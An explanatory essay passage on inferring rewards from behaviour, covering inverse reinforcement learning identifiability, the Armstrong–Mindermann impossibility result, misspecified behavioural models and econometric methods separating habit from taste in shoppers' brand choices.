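The agent now gains h(s′) when it arrives in a new state and loses it again when it leaves. Over a whole path these gains and losses cancel, apart from −h at the starting state, which the agent can't change, so its best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell were interested in this result because it lets a programmer add hints to a reward, such as points for getting closer to a goal, without changing the best policy. The same result means that someone trying to recover the reward from the agent's choices can't tell the hints from the goal.

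Their invariance still holds when the dynamics change if the reward depends on the state the agent actually reaches. In the coin-toss environment, an agent rewarded for waking up with A in place would receive that reward half the time, whatever it chose. But the analyst's reward depends only on the state and action. It has the old transitions built in, so the agent still receives it for choosing A even when that choice no longer leads to A.

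One solution is to estimate the shaping term separately and discard it. Rawat and Rust describe such a method by Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), who tested it on a simulated four-legged robot. After they disabled two of the robot's legs, a controller trained on the recovered reward developed a new crawling gait, while one trained by a method that leaves the dynamics mixed into the reward failed completely. The method's guarantee holds for deterministic dynamics and rewards that depend only on the state.

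That restriction rules out habits, but it also rules out much else. In the two-option example, if the reward depended only on the state, A and B could differ only in the future they led to. That difference is the same after A as after B, so the agent would choose A equally often in both states. An agent that repeats 90% of its choices doesn't, so the analyst can reject the state-only reward. But she would also have to reject it for a planner whose reward really is lower when it switches.

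Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002) that an analyst can't recover the rewards in a dynamic discrete-choice model unless she first fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the rewards of one reference option. Once she has fixed them, the choices determine everything else exactly, with no equations left over to test the assumptions.

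They also showed that a variable that changes the future without changing today's rewards could replace an assumed discount factor. Suppose that in spring the bus company learns that engines will cost more from September. Today's costs don't change, so a myopic manager does nothing different in the summer. Neither does a manager with a routine. A planner brings some replacements forward. If Zurcher had done so, a fixed mileage routine could not explain it. If he hadn't, the analyst could rule out that he planned much, but she still couldn't tell whether he was following a routine or being myopic.

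### Watching the agent in two environments

Choices in one environment leave n numbers undetermined, but choices in a second environment might determine them. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* gives the conditions under which they do. Suppose two planners have the same reward function but different discount factors or transition probabilities. The inversion formula then gives two expressions for r(s,a), and setting them equal for every state and action produces nk linear equations in 2n unknown values. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the values, and therefore the reward, up to a constant.

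In the simulated problem with 10 states, 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.95, a program had recovered the wrong reward from a complete policy. When Cao, Cohen and Szpruch also gave the program the agent's policy for a discount factor of 0.25, it consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller than before.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned the condition into one that an analyst can check. She writes the equations as a matrix with 2n columns, one for each unknown value, and calculates its rank, which is the number of independent columns. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. If she knows that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, she can use a similar test to check whether two agents are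 enough to recover the weights. This test is easier to pass when there are fewer features.

Some rewards can't be fully identified, no matter how many agents are observed. If the state includes something that develops independently of the actions and the rest of the state, such as the weather, nobody can learn how much the agent enjoys sunshine for its own sake. That part of the reward is the same for every action, now and later, so it never affects a choice. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition, under which a reward recovered from two environments leads to the right policy in a third even though it isn't fully identified.

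A deadline can provide the information that would otherwise come from a second environment. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2021) studies planners with a fixed end date and a reward that stays the same over time. In the last period the agent has no future to consider, so the log odds of its choices directly reflect differences in reward. Comparing earlier periods with the last one then reveals how the agent values the states it can move to.

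Identification also requires that the agent be able to reach every state in the same number of steps. An agent that alternates strictly between two sets of states, say day shifts and night shifts, cannot do this. The analyst can then add c to every reward in one set and subtract c/γ from every reward in the other without changing any choice.

### What a habit looks like in two environments

All these results assume that the agent optimises the same reward in both environments. Otherwise, there is no reason to set the two expressions for r equal. The theorem of Cao, Cohen and Szpruch allows, in a sense, for this assumption to fail, because it concludes that either no reward fits both policies or exactly one does, up to a constant. An analyst might hope that the first case always holds for habitual agents.

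An experimenter could vary the habitual agent's effective discount factor by ending the task at random after 10% of choices in one condition (γ = 0.9) and 75% in the other (γ = 0.25). The agent would still repeat 90% of its choices in both. If the analyst sets the reward for B to 0, she gets a reward for A of +0.22 after a previous A and −4.17 after a previous B in the first condition, and +1.65 and −2.75 in the second. Because these rewards disagree, she concludes that something is wrong.

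But if she drops the anchor and uses the two conditions to determine the reward, as the theorem permits, she finds one that fits both. This is the log-policy reward from the last section, here −0.11 for repeating and −2.30 for switching, plus any constant. Planning ahead makes no difference under that reward, so it fits for any discount factor and transition probabilities. A habit whose probabilities are the same everywhere will therefore always look like a stable taste for repetition. The theorem guarantees that no other reward fits, as long as the two conditions differ enough.

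The anchor matters for the same reason. If the analyst had fixed the average of A and B at zero in each state, she would have found +1.10 for repeating and −1.10 for switching in both conditions, so the estimates would have agreed.

If the rewards anchored at B disagree between the two conditions, the anchor, the discount factors and the assumption of planning can't all be right. The disagreement doesn't prove that the agent has a habit, because a planner who really loses 2.20 units whenever it switches would also repeat 90% of the time in both conditions and produce the same disagreement. Whether that loss should count as part of the agent's welfare is a separate question.

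Without an anchor, the analyst can still use the two conditions to detect a habit that changes in strength. The log odds of choosing A equal a lead plus κ if the previous choice was A, and the lead minus κ if it was B. When the analyst sets the two expressions for the reward equal, the future adds the same amount to the log odds in both states, so changing the discount factor can change the lead but not κ. If the agent repeats its previous choice 90% of the time in one condition (κ = 2.20) and 80% in the other (κ = 1.39), with no overall lean towards A or B, no reward fits both conditions. This could happen if the habit grew stronger in the condition with longer runs of choices.

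Facts about prices can also help recover a reward function. The log-policy reward fits Zurcher's routine at every discount factor, but it makes replacing an engine about a quarter as costly at 400,000 miles as at zero. The price of a new engine doesn't depend on the mileage of the old one. Because this anchor is a fact rather than a convention, the conflict is some evidence against the log-policy reward.

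Changing the price would give a clearer result. Suppose the price of an engine rises by 10%. In Rust's fitted myopic model, an engine would need about 52,000 more miles to have the same monthly chance of replacement as before. A manager with a routine would keep replacing engines at the same mileages, so the analyst would again infer a replacement cost of 7.31. But each of those units would represent 10% more dollars. She would have to conclude that the weight Zurcher put on each dollar fell by about 9% in the same month that prices rose.

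Other changes in the environment are less informative. Suppose a second depot keeps the same routine but drives its buses twice as far each month. With γ = 0.9999, the extra monthly cost implied at 400,000 miles rises only from about $195 to about $203, far too little to detect with 60 replacements. These two depots could pass a rank test for being sufficiently different, even though comparing them is almost useless in practice. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch similarly note that their equations can have a unique solution and still magnify small errors in the estimated probabilities.

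### Recent work on anchors and inference

Anchoring on a single action can also make estimates unreliable. The calculation needs the log of that action's probability in every state, which is hard to estimate in states where the agent rarely takes the action. Zurcher hardly ever replaced an engine with low mileage, so without Rust's straight-line cost function, an analyst would have very little basis for an estimate for those engines.

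*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) therefore uses the broader anchor, the average reward under a reference policy, which may spread its choices over many actions. The analyst estimates the agent's policy with an ordinary classifier and solves for the values by regression. In the experiments, this was more stable than an earlier method that relied on one anchor action, especially when that action was rare or there were many possible actions. The reference policy can also come from outside data. In medicine, for example, records of how patients fared under standard care could fix its average reward.

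Sometimes the situation supplies an anchor. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and co-authors of people reading serialised fiction, who decide after each episode whether to pay for the next or stop. Lee and co-authors set the reward for stopping at zero and assume that no later rewards follow from it, which lets them separate the pleasure of an episode from the hope of better ones to come. These assumptions are plausible for a reader who closes the app and forgets the story, but less so for one who stops tonight out of tiredness and returns tomorrow, or who reads on every evening simply because it is evening.

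The other recent advance concerns error bars. Rust could calculate standard errors because his model had only a few parameters. Machine-learning methods fit far more flexible policies, but small biases in those fits carry over into the recovered reward and make the usual confidence intervals unreliable. Van der Laan and colleagues derive a correction that removes the leading part of this bias. Under their conditions, the resulting intervals for values and other summaries of the reward under a chosen anchor are valid in large samples and as narrow as the data allow.

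These intervals still assume that the behavioural model is correct. Suppose an analyst records 10,000 choices, half of them made after A, by the agent that repeats its previous choice 90% of the time, and fixes the reward of B at 0. Her 95% interval for the reward of A after A is about 2.11 to 2.29 if she assumes γ = 0, but about 0.20 to 0.24 if she assumes γ = 0.9.

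## A proof that behaviour alone does not separate habit from reward

To infer a reward from choices, the analyst has so far had to assume something about how the agent decides, for example that Zurcher planned ahead or that the commuter's default didn't depend on today's payoffs. It would be better to infer the decision process from the choices too, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even unlimited data on behaviour can't identify it. They also argued that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

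### Planners and rewards

The proof models the agent as a reward function R and a *planner* p, the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's biases, and a behavioural model is the analyst's guess at the planner. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

The analyst has ideal data. She knows the environment and what the agent would do in every state, and the agent's choices are deterministic. A state can include the agent's whole history, so the agent may have a memory.

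Suppose that the commuter always takes the road she took the day before. At least three pairs are compatible with this policy:

| Planner | Reward | The commuter, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for repeating, 0 for switching | loves repetition and gets it |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for repeating, 0 for switching | hates repetition and always does what she hates most |
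| Indifferent: returns the same policy for every reward function | 0 for everything | repeats without regard to reward |

The indifferent planner represents pure habit. Armstrong and Mindermann pair it with a reward of zero, but any other reward would fit the choices equally well, including one that strongly favours the highway. The choices therefore do not restrict the reward function. The greedy and indifferent pairs correspond to the two extreme descriptions of the simulated agent, all reward and all habit. The anti-greedy pair is new and more worrying for anyone who wants to help the commuter, because it reverses what counts as help.

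Regret is the reward someone gives up by not following the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and co-authors to show that, whatever a helper does, some compatible reward function makes the helper's regret at least half the maximum possible regret.

Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help here, although it did for planners with a known discount factor. Suppose the commuter switches to the highway whenever its toll falls below a dollar. This rules out a habit that depends only on yesterday's road, but she could still be an indifferent planner who follows a rule based on tolls without caring about money, much as Zurcher could have followed a mileage routine without caring about costs. So the theorem covers more than habits in the ordinary sense, and part of its strength comes from allowing such odd planners.

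### Does simplicity help?

The natural reply is that an analyst who prefers short explanations should choose the sensible planner, because odd planners are complicated. A rule book covering every combination of tolls and traffic would be very long, while "take the best road, at −0.1 per minute and −0.5 per dollar" is short.

But the indifferent planner can contain the same short program instead of a rule book. It ignores whatever reward function it receives, scores the roads with its own weights of −0.1 per minute and −0.5 per dollar, and takes the best. The commuter's reward is now formally zero, and the explanation is only a line or so longer.

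Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, called its Kolmogorov complexity. A program for the simplest pair compatible with the policy can be extended to produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward, and a few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the table. If these steps add at most c to the program's length, each of the three pairs is within c of the lowest possible complexity. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward also changes the length by at most c, so a sensible reward function and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

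How much this proves depends on c, which varies with the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if its c seems intuitively small. They concede that in some languages the sensible pair is a single symbol and every other pair is extremely long.

Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability, so even if c were only 10 bits, the sensible pair could be about a thousand times as probable as the indifferent one. No amount of observed behaviour would change those odds, because both pairs predict the same choices.

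So the proof alone doesn't show that a preference for simplicity picks the wrong pair. The sensible pair would also have to be much longer than the shortest one, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. In one experiment they cite, the digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of those people would have to say how large this bias is for each product and each person, and these details make the account longer. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so an account has to settle many questions that the policy leaves open.

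For human beings, the sensible account of behaviour is plausibly not among the shortest. For the simulated agents' choices after the first, however, the sensible account is "ignore the rewards and usually repeat", which is also one of the shortest. Simplicity still can't show that it is right, because "loves repetition" is about as short.

Other measures of simplicity also fail to separate habit from reward. If a program's running time counts as well as its length, versions of all three pairs remain near the minimum complexity. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex would exclude them, but it would allow mixtures, such as a commuter who is indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

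Whether the commuter chooses her route out of habit or for its reward matters to someone deciding whether to build her a faster road, but not to someone who only wants to predict her route. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, compares the situation to two theories that make identical predictions, either of which would work equally well for forecasting.

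### Assumptions that restore inference

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst needs *normative assumptions*. These are beliefs about what people want or what counts as roughly rational, and she can't derive them from behaviour. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives.

The theorem also does not rule out using evidence other than behaviour. In an example from the paper, Alice holds a very strong hand at poker, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that she will lose. The calculations differ, so someone who could read Alice's algorithm might be able to tell which one she made. They would still need to know what the variables in the algorithm stand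 for, which is hard to work out when the algorithm is in a brain.

A more common approach is to give the analyst a short list of planners. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), who used Bayesian inference to estimate people's biases and preferences together. The biases included planning only a few steps ahead and hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls quickly over short delays and more slowly over longer ones. Leaving the indifferent and anti-greedy planners off the list rules them out. But if the list has no planner with a habit, the analyst can't detect one and will attribute any repetition to something else.

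Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to do without a list of biases. They trained a neural network to act as the planner and used it to infer the rewards. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that the agent plans the same way in similar environments. In one version, they also assumed that the analyst knows the true reward in some of the tasks. In the other, the analyst knows none of the rewards but assumes that the planner is close to optimal, so the network is first trained to imitate an optimal planner.

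Shah and colleagues tested both versions on twelve simulated agents in small grid worlds. Six were an optimal agent, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one, an underconfident one and two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, and the other six were noisy copies of these. They then planned optimally for each inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned. Across all twelve agents, the average was about 90% for the version with some known rewards and about 86% for the version that started from an optimal planner. For the same network, it was 80% when the network was trained to assume Boltzmann-rational agents and 67% when it was trained to assume optimal ones.

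The network's own errors reduced its performance, though. For the optimal agent, an exact planning algorithm earned 98%, while the version with known rewards earned 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the planner. But the exact algorithm depended heavily on having the right model, and it earned only 9% when the agent was Boltzmann-rational.

The result that best illustrates the impossibility theorem came from networks that did not start as optimal planners and had no known rewards. After its planner and rewards were trained together, one such network predicted 72% of the optimal agent's moves in new grid worlds, compared with 64% for the network that had started as an optimal planner. But its inferred rewards earned less than 3% of the maximum, so it had learned to predict the agent's behaviour without learning the agent's rewards.

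Neither of the added assumptions is reliable for habitual agents, which Shah and colleagues didn't simulate. Assuming that the planner is close to optimal excludes the anti-greedy planner, but it also excludes the indifferent one. If the commuter is habitual and the reward can depend on the road she took yesterday, an analyst who makes this assumption will wrongly conclude that she likes repetition.

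Known rewards are more promising. From the choices of the commuter who always drives along the river, we can infer only that the river road's lead plus κ is about 3. Suppose she also drives for a delivery firm that pays a known bonus for each route, and we estimate from her choices there that κ = 2. If she is equally persistent on her commute, the river road leads by about 1. But Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks, and a habit from ten years of commuting may well be stronger than one from a month of deliveries.

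### When a known bias makes inference easier

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, avoided the errors of a neural network by giving the analyst an exact model of the agent's bias. In small random environments, all but one of the types of bias they tried led, at some strength, to better inferences than rational behaviour did. They had expected biased agents to be harder to learn from.

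In a driving simulation, a car that planned seven steps ahead merged into the same gap under each of four reward functions, so the analyst learned almost nothing about its reward from watching it. A car that planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake when its reward for speed was high, and merged when that reward was low. It drove worse, but the analyst could infer something about its reward because its behaviour depended on it.

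The analyst has to know about the bias for this to work. When Chan and colleagues modelled biased agents as Boltzmann-rational, the inferences were often worse than if the analyst had ignored the behaviour and kept her initial beliefs. A short-sighted agent may take a small reward nearby because it hasn't noticed a large one further away, and the analyst then concludes that the two are worth about the same. But a model with the right type of bias and the wrong strength often did much better than the Boltzmann model.

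The earlier calculation didn't include habits, but we can do a similar one for the commuter. Her choices tell us nothing about the reward if they are purely habitual, but a partial habit usually just makes learning slower. If the river road leads by 1 and the analyst knows that κ = 2, each morning gives the analyst about a third as much information about the lead as it would without the habit, because most mornings follow a river day and are easy to predict.

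A known habit can help if the analyst controls where the commuter starts. Suppose the river road leads by 5. Without a habit, she takes it on 99.3% of mornings, so it takes a very long record to distinguish a lead of 5 from a lead of 6. If she has a habit with a known κ of 4 and the city closed the river road the day before, she goes back to it with probability 73%. Each such morning is about 30 times as informative as one without the habit, because the habit offsets most of the river road's lead and makes her choice less predictable.

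### The cost of a wrong behavioural model

No behavioural model will be exactly right, so it matters how quickly the inferred reward becomes less accurate as the model gets worse. Two lines of theoretical work suggest rather different answers.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, define a behavioural model as a function f from rewards to policies. The model's ambiguity is a set T of changes to the reward. The model determines the reward "up to T" if two rewards produce the same policy exactly when a change in T turns one into the other. For a static Boltzmann model with known λ, for example, T consists of adding the same constant to every option's reward.

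If the analyst's model f is misspecified, the agent follows some other function g. Roughly, f is robust to g if inverting f still recovers a reward that is equivalent, or close enough, to the true one.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) applies these ideas to optimal agents, Boltzmann-rational agents and agents that maximise reward plus entropy. For all three, the ambiguity is again guaranteed to be harmless only in the environment where the analyst inferred the reward. The models are robust to some kinds of misspecification, but even a slightly wrong discount factor or transition function can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

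In a later paper, Skalse and Abate consider agents that don't discount exponentially. In their example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising a step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits a step after that have a reward of 30. The agent divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. At home, it values the plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1, so it buys the membership. At the gym, it values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home. Only exponential discounting rules out such reversals in every case. Skalse and Abate show that for other kinds of discounting, an analyst generally can't work out from the policy what would be best for the agent, even if the analyst knows exactly how the agent discounts.

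*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. The pessimistic result concerns actions on a continuous scale, such as steering angles. For any set of recorded actions, there is an agent whose policy is almost identical to the model's but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. This agent favours tiny intervals around exactly the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues consider such an agent contrived and unlikely. It cannot arise in a choice between two roads, because those actions are not on a continuous scale.

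The optimistic result bounds the error in the reward weights. Let D be the average KL divergence between the agent's true choice probabilities and the ones that the model assigns under the true reward. Suppose also that the log probability of every choice curves downwards as the reward weights change, with a curvature of at least m. Then

expected squared error in the weights ≤ 2D / m

So a better model guarantees a tighter limit on the error. Hong and colleagues tested this in grid worlds and a moon-landing game, including one experiment based on ten human players, and found that the error itself shrank as the model improved.

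The two sets of results are compatible because a bound can be true but too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues also bound D for an agent whose discount factor differs from the model's. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, that bound is 200. D is only about 0.04 when the commuter takes the river road on 85% of mornings and the model predicts 73%. Skalse and Abate add that a small squared difference between two reward functions doesn't guarantee similar behaviour, and that the optimistic result assumes a single best-fitting reward, which is rare in practice.

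### Leaving out persistence

None of these papers includes habits among its biases, so what follows is an inference from their results and the logit with a persistence term. Let ℓ be the river road's true lead, and suppose that an analyst with a long record ignores yesterday's road. Her estimate of the lead is

log[ (1 + exp(κ + ℓ)) / (1 + exp(κ − ℓ)) ]

For a true lead of 1 and κ = 2, this gives 1.74, the familiar overestimate of about 70%. Doubling κ to 4 raises it only to 1.96. The estimate never exceeds twice the true lead and never has the wrong sign, however strong the persistence. Leaving out persistence is therefore a fairly mild mistake in a long record with constant payoffs.

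The bound of Hong and colleagues holds here but is very loose. With κ = 2, D is about 0.21. The curvature m is at most 0.023, because the commuter is so predictable after a river day that her choices provide little information about the lead. The bound therefore allows an error of more than 4 in the lead, while the actual error is 0.74.

Getting κ roughly right removes most of the error, as Chan and colleagues found for other biases. If the true κ is 2, the analyst estimates a lead of 1.22 when she assumes 1 and 0.92 when she assumes 3.

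Short records, which also misled the analyst of the simulated agents, can even give the estimate the wrong sign. Suppose that many commuters with κ = 4 have been taking the river road when a new bridge makes the highway better by 1. Over the next ten mornings, they still take the river road 78% of the time. An analyst who sees only those ten mornings and omits a persistence term would estimate that the river road is better by 1.25 and wrongly advise the city that commuters don't want the bridge.

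## Shoppers who keep buying the same brand

An analyst who adds a persistence term to her model can avoid mistaking a slow response for a dislike of the new bridge. But the term can still mislead her, because it also picks up differences in taste between people. Economists have studied this problem mostly with shoppers, because store scanners and household panels record what thousands of families buy over several years.

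Suppose that half of all households buy margarine brand A with probability 0.9 each week and brand B otherwise, while the other half buy A with probability 0.1. No household has a habit, because its choice doesn't depend on what it bought last, but 82% of purchases in the pooled data repeat the previous week's brand. Fitting a logit with a persistence term κ but no allowance for differences in taste gives κ = log(0.82/0.18), or about 1.5.

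That mistake could be expensive for the makers of brand B. If κ were 1.5, households that tried B during a one-week discount would be more likely to buy it the week after, and those later purchases would recover part of the discount's cost. If households differ only in taste, sales of B fall back as soon as the price goes up again.

The distinction goes back to James Heckman's *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981). Heckman used *true* state dependence (many economists say structural) to mean a causal effect of past choices on later ones, and *spurious* state dependence to mean repetition that comes only from lasting tastes.

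### Two problems with short records

The analyst could try to fix this by giving every household its own taste parameter and estimating all of these together with κ. Suppose she has four purchases per household and uses the first only as the previous choice for the second. In the margarine example, her estimate of κ then settles at about −1.5 as the number of households grows. She would now conclude that households like to switch, using the same data that had suggested a strong habit.

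This happens because she has to estimate each household's taste from only three choices. If a household bought A in two of them, the model fits a taste that gives A a share of about two thirds. But once that total is fixed, an A in one week leaves fewer A's for the other weeks, so the purchases seem to alternate more than they should. Econometricians call this the *incidental-parameters problem*. Longer records help, but adding households doesn't, because each one brings another taste to estimate.

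Alternatively, the analyst can assume that tastes follow some distribution, such as a bell curve, and estimate its mean and spread. But a household's first recorded purchase usually follows years of unrecorded ones, so it depends on the household's taste, and the analyst has to specify how. This is the *initial-conditions problem*. Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo (2018) explain in *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* that the data don't determine how first choices depend on tastes, and that a wrong assumption about this can seriously bias the other estimates.

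### Chamberlain's comparison

In *Heterogeneity, omitted variable bias, and duration dependence* (1985), Gary Chamberlain set out a method that avoids both problems by comparing households that bought the same brands equally often but in a different order.

Let ℓ be how much one household prefers A to B, on the logit scale. After buying A, the household buys A again with probability exp(ℓ + κ)/D and B with probability 1/D, where D = exp(ℓ + κ) + 1. After buying B, it buys A with probability exp(ℓ)/E and B again with probability exp(κ)/E, where E = exp(ℓ) + exp(κ).

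Now take households whose first purchase is A and whose fourth is B, with one of each in between. Given the first purchase, the probabilities of the two possible sequences are

A, A, B, B: exp(ℓ + κ) · 1 · exp(κ) / (D²E)

A, B, A, B: 1 · exp(ℓ) · 1 / (D²E)

The denominators are the same, because both households choose twice after an A and once after a B. Dividing one probability by the other also cancels exp(ℓ), which leaves

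P(A, A, B, B) / P(A, B, A, B) = exp(2κ)

The ratio is the same whether a household loves A or strongly dislikes it. So the analyst can pool all households, whatever the distribution of their tastes, without knowing why their first purchase was A.

If she counts 272 households with the first sequence and 100 with the second, the log of the ratio is 1.0 and κ is 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.06. Many econometricians attach the whole effect of the last choice to one option and would report this as a coefficient of 1. In the example without habits, each sequence has a probability of 0.9² × 0.1², or 0.81%, in both halves of the population, so the two counts should be about equal, which correctly gives κ = 0.

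With longer records, the analyst compares all sequences that have the same first brand, the same last brand and the same number of A's. Among these, the probability of a sequence is proportional to exp(κ × the number of repeats).

The drawback of this robustness is that the method uses very little of the data. With four purchases, only the two sequences above and their mirror images, which start with B and end with A, are informative. In the example, 3.2% of households have one of these sequences. A family that buys A four times in a row is uninformative because either a strong taste for A or a strong habit would explain its choices.

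The method also discards households' tastes. An analyst who knows only κ can't say how many households like A, so she can't predict how a higher price would change A's market share. Aguirregabiria and colleagues point out that such predictions require the distribution of tastes. The analyst has to either return to the kind of assumption the method was designed to avoid or settle for a range of predictions.

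The method also doesn't protect against changing tastes, because the cancellation requires ℓ to stay the same for all four purchases. The simulated agent from earlier always takes the better of two options, and a hidden payoff swaps with probability 0.05. This agent has no habit, but it produces A, A, B, B 361 times as often as A, B, A, B, so Chamberlain's formula gives the same false κ of 2.94 as the ordinary logit did. Kwak, Martin and Wooldridge (2018) found a related weakness in simulations of the conditional logit, which removes tastes in a similar way. When unseen shocks carried over from one period to the next, the estimated weights on other variables were biased, and the bias was larger when the shocks were more persistent or the record was shorter.

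### Prices, planning and coupons

Real shoppers also face changing prices, which change A's lead from week to week. Bo Honoré and Ekaterini Kyriazidou (2000) showed that the comparison still works for households that face the same prices at their third and fourth purchases. If ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ are a household's leads at the second and third purchases, the ratio becomes

exp(2κ + ℓ₂ − ℓ₃)

The household's taste is part of both leads, so it cancels in the difference and leaves only the change in prices. If a dollar counts for 1 on the logit scale and A was a dollar cheaper at the second purchase than at the third, the ratio is about 2.7 times what it would be with constant prices. The analyst can estimate both the price weight and κ by comparing households that faced different price changes.

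Prices seldom match exactly, so in practice the analyst includes near matches and gives the closest ones the most weight. This makes the estimates improve more slowly with sample size than ordinary estimates do. If prices rise steadily, there may be no good matches.

More recent methods, which Shin (2026) surveys in *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Process and Unobserved Heterogeneity*, avoid the matching. They use a combination of sequences that averages to zero for every possible taste. Without prices, one such combination is the number of A, A, B, B households minus exp(2κ) times the number of A, B, A, B households. Honoré and Weidner (2024) showed how to find such combinations, called moment conditions, when the model includes prices and other variables. Dobronyi and co-authors (2024) recovered part of what Chamberlain's method discards by deriving the tightest possible bounds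 on average effects.

Aguirregabiria and colleagues extended Chamberlain's method to agents who plan ahead. The method still works if the last brand bought is the only thing that carries over from week to week, even though the value of future choices depends on tastes in a complicated way. Buying A today then leads to the same future whether the household bought A or B last week, so the future adds the same amount to A's lead in both cases and cancels along with the household's taste. Each household can even have its own discount factor.

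This works only partly if the time a household has stayed with its brand also matters. An analyst then cannot identify some effects of duration for households that plan ahead, though they could for short-sighted ones. That limit matters for habits, which plausibly get stronger the longer they last.

All these methods assume that prices don't respond to the household's own past choices. A store violates this assumption if it sends a coupon to each household that has just bought a rival brand. Shin studies the case in which the chance of a coupon depends on the household's last coupon and last choice, and the rule may differ between households. The analyst can remove the effects of both the tastes and the coupon rules only by comparing sequences that agree in so many respects that their relative probabilities no longer depend on the weights she wants to estimate, however long the records are.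 Shin also proves that no other method can determine the weights without further assumptions, and proposes two that would be enough, one about the coupon rule and one about how the record begins.

### Margarine and orange juice

Most studies of supermarket data model how tastes are distributed across households, because the analysts want to predict sales and prices. *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2010), one of the best-known, analysed purchases of margarine and orange juice. Dubé and his colleagues let tastes follow a mixture of bell curves, which can take almost any shape, and still found that households were more likely to buy the brand they had bought last. The estimated persistence disappeared when they shuffled the order of each household's purchases, which removes any effect of the last purchase without changing the household's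 tastes.

Dubé and colleagues also considered whether tastes might drift, so that a household buys B several times because it likes B that month. Discounts help test this, because a household that switches to B because it is on sale has not necessarily developed a taste for it. If the household buys B again at full price, the earlier purchase is probably the reason. They concluded that drifting tastes did not explain the persistence.

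They then compared three explanations for why a past purchase matters. Buying or eating a brand might make a household like it more, which they call loyalty. Or the household might stick to its brand because looking for others takes effort, in which case a display of another brand should weaken the persistence. Finally, the household might not know how good the other brands are, in which case the persistence should fade as it learns. The data fitted loyalty, but not the other two explanations.

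If loyalty means that the household enjoys its usual brand more, κ belongs in the reward. But a habit that ignores payoffs could produce the same test results, since a display or more experience might not weaken it. So an analyst who accepts all of these results may still not know whether a household would be worse off if its brand disappeared.

### How the first purchase changes the estimate

Later work showed that the estimate of κ depends heavily on how the analyst treats the first purchase. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019) compared two common shortcuts in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*. Some analysts assume that a household has no brand loyalty when its record starts. They then mistake repetition caused by existing loyalty for taste, and underestimate κ. Others use the first recorded purchase as the starting brand but treat it as random. Because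 a household that starts with A probably likes A, these analysts attribute later purchases of A to loyalty when they come from taste, and overestimate κ.

Simonov and colleagues simulated 2,000 households that made 30 shopping trips each, with an average κ of 1. Assuming no initial loyalty gave an average estimate of 0.76, while treating each household's first brand as a matter of chance gave 3.04. With five purchases per household, the estimates were 0.43 and 4.17, respectively. Even after 100 purchases, which would take most households well over a decade, assuming no initial loyalty still gave a slightly low estimate. The records contain less information than their length suggests, because 45% of the simulated households never left their first brand in 30 trips.

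Their own method assumes that the market has been stable for a long time. For any given taste and κ, the analyst can then calculate how often a household would be loyal to each brand in the long run and use these frequencies as the probabilities of its starting brand. In the simulation with 30 trips, the estimates averaged 1.07. The assumption is reasonable for margarine but would be poor for a newly launched product.

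They then applied all three approaches to the margarine data that Dubé and colleagues used, which cover 429 Denver households with about 17 purchases each. The values of κ and the price weight in the table are averages across households.

| Treatment of the starting brand | κ | Price weight | Spread of tastes across households, by brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loyalty at the start | 0.67 | −2.66 | 2.0 to 5.0 |
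| First purchase, treated as chance | 3.10 | −2.74 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Long-run frequencies | 1.14 | −2.23 | 1.9 to 3.8 |

The last column gives the lowest and highest standard deviation of taste among the four brands. Households repeat purchases equally often in all three rows, so the more of this repetition a model attributes to the last purchase, the less is left for differences in taste to explain.

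Dubé and colleagues had assumed no initial loyalty. Simonov and colleagues write that this assumption led the earlier study to underestimate loyalty by more than half, although the shortfall is about 41% based on the estimates in the table. The correction is larger in money terms because the price weight also changes. The price difference that would offset the effect of the last purchase roughly doubles.

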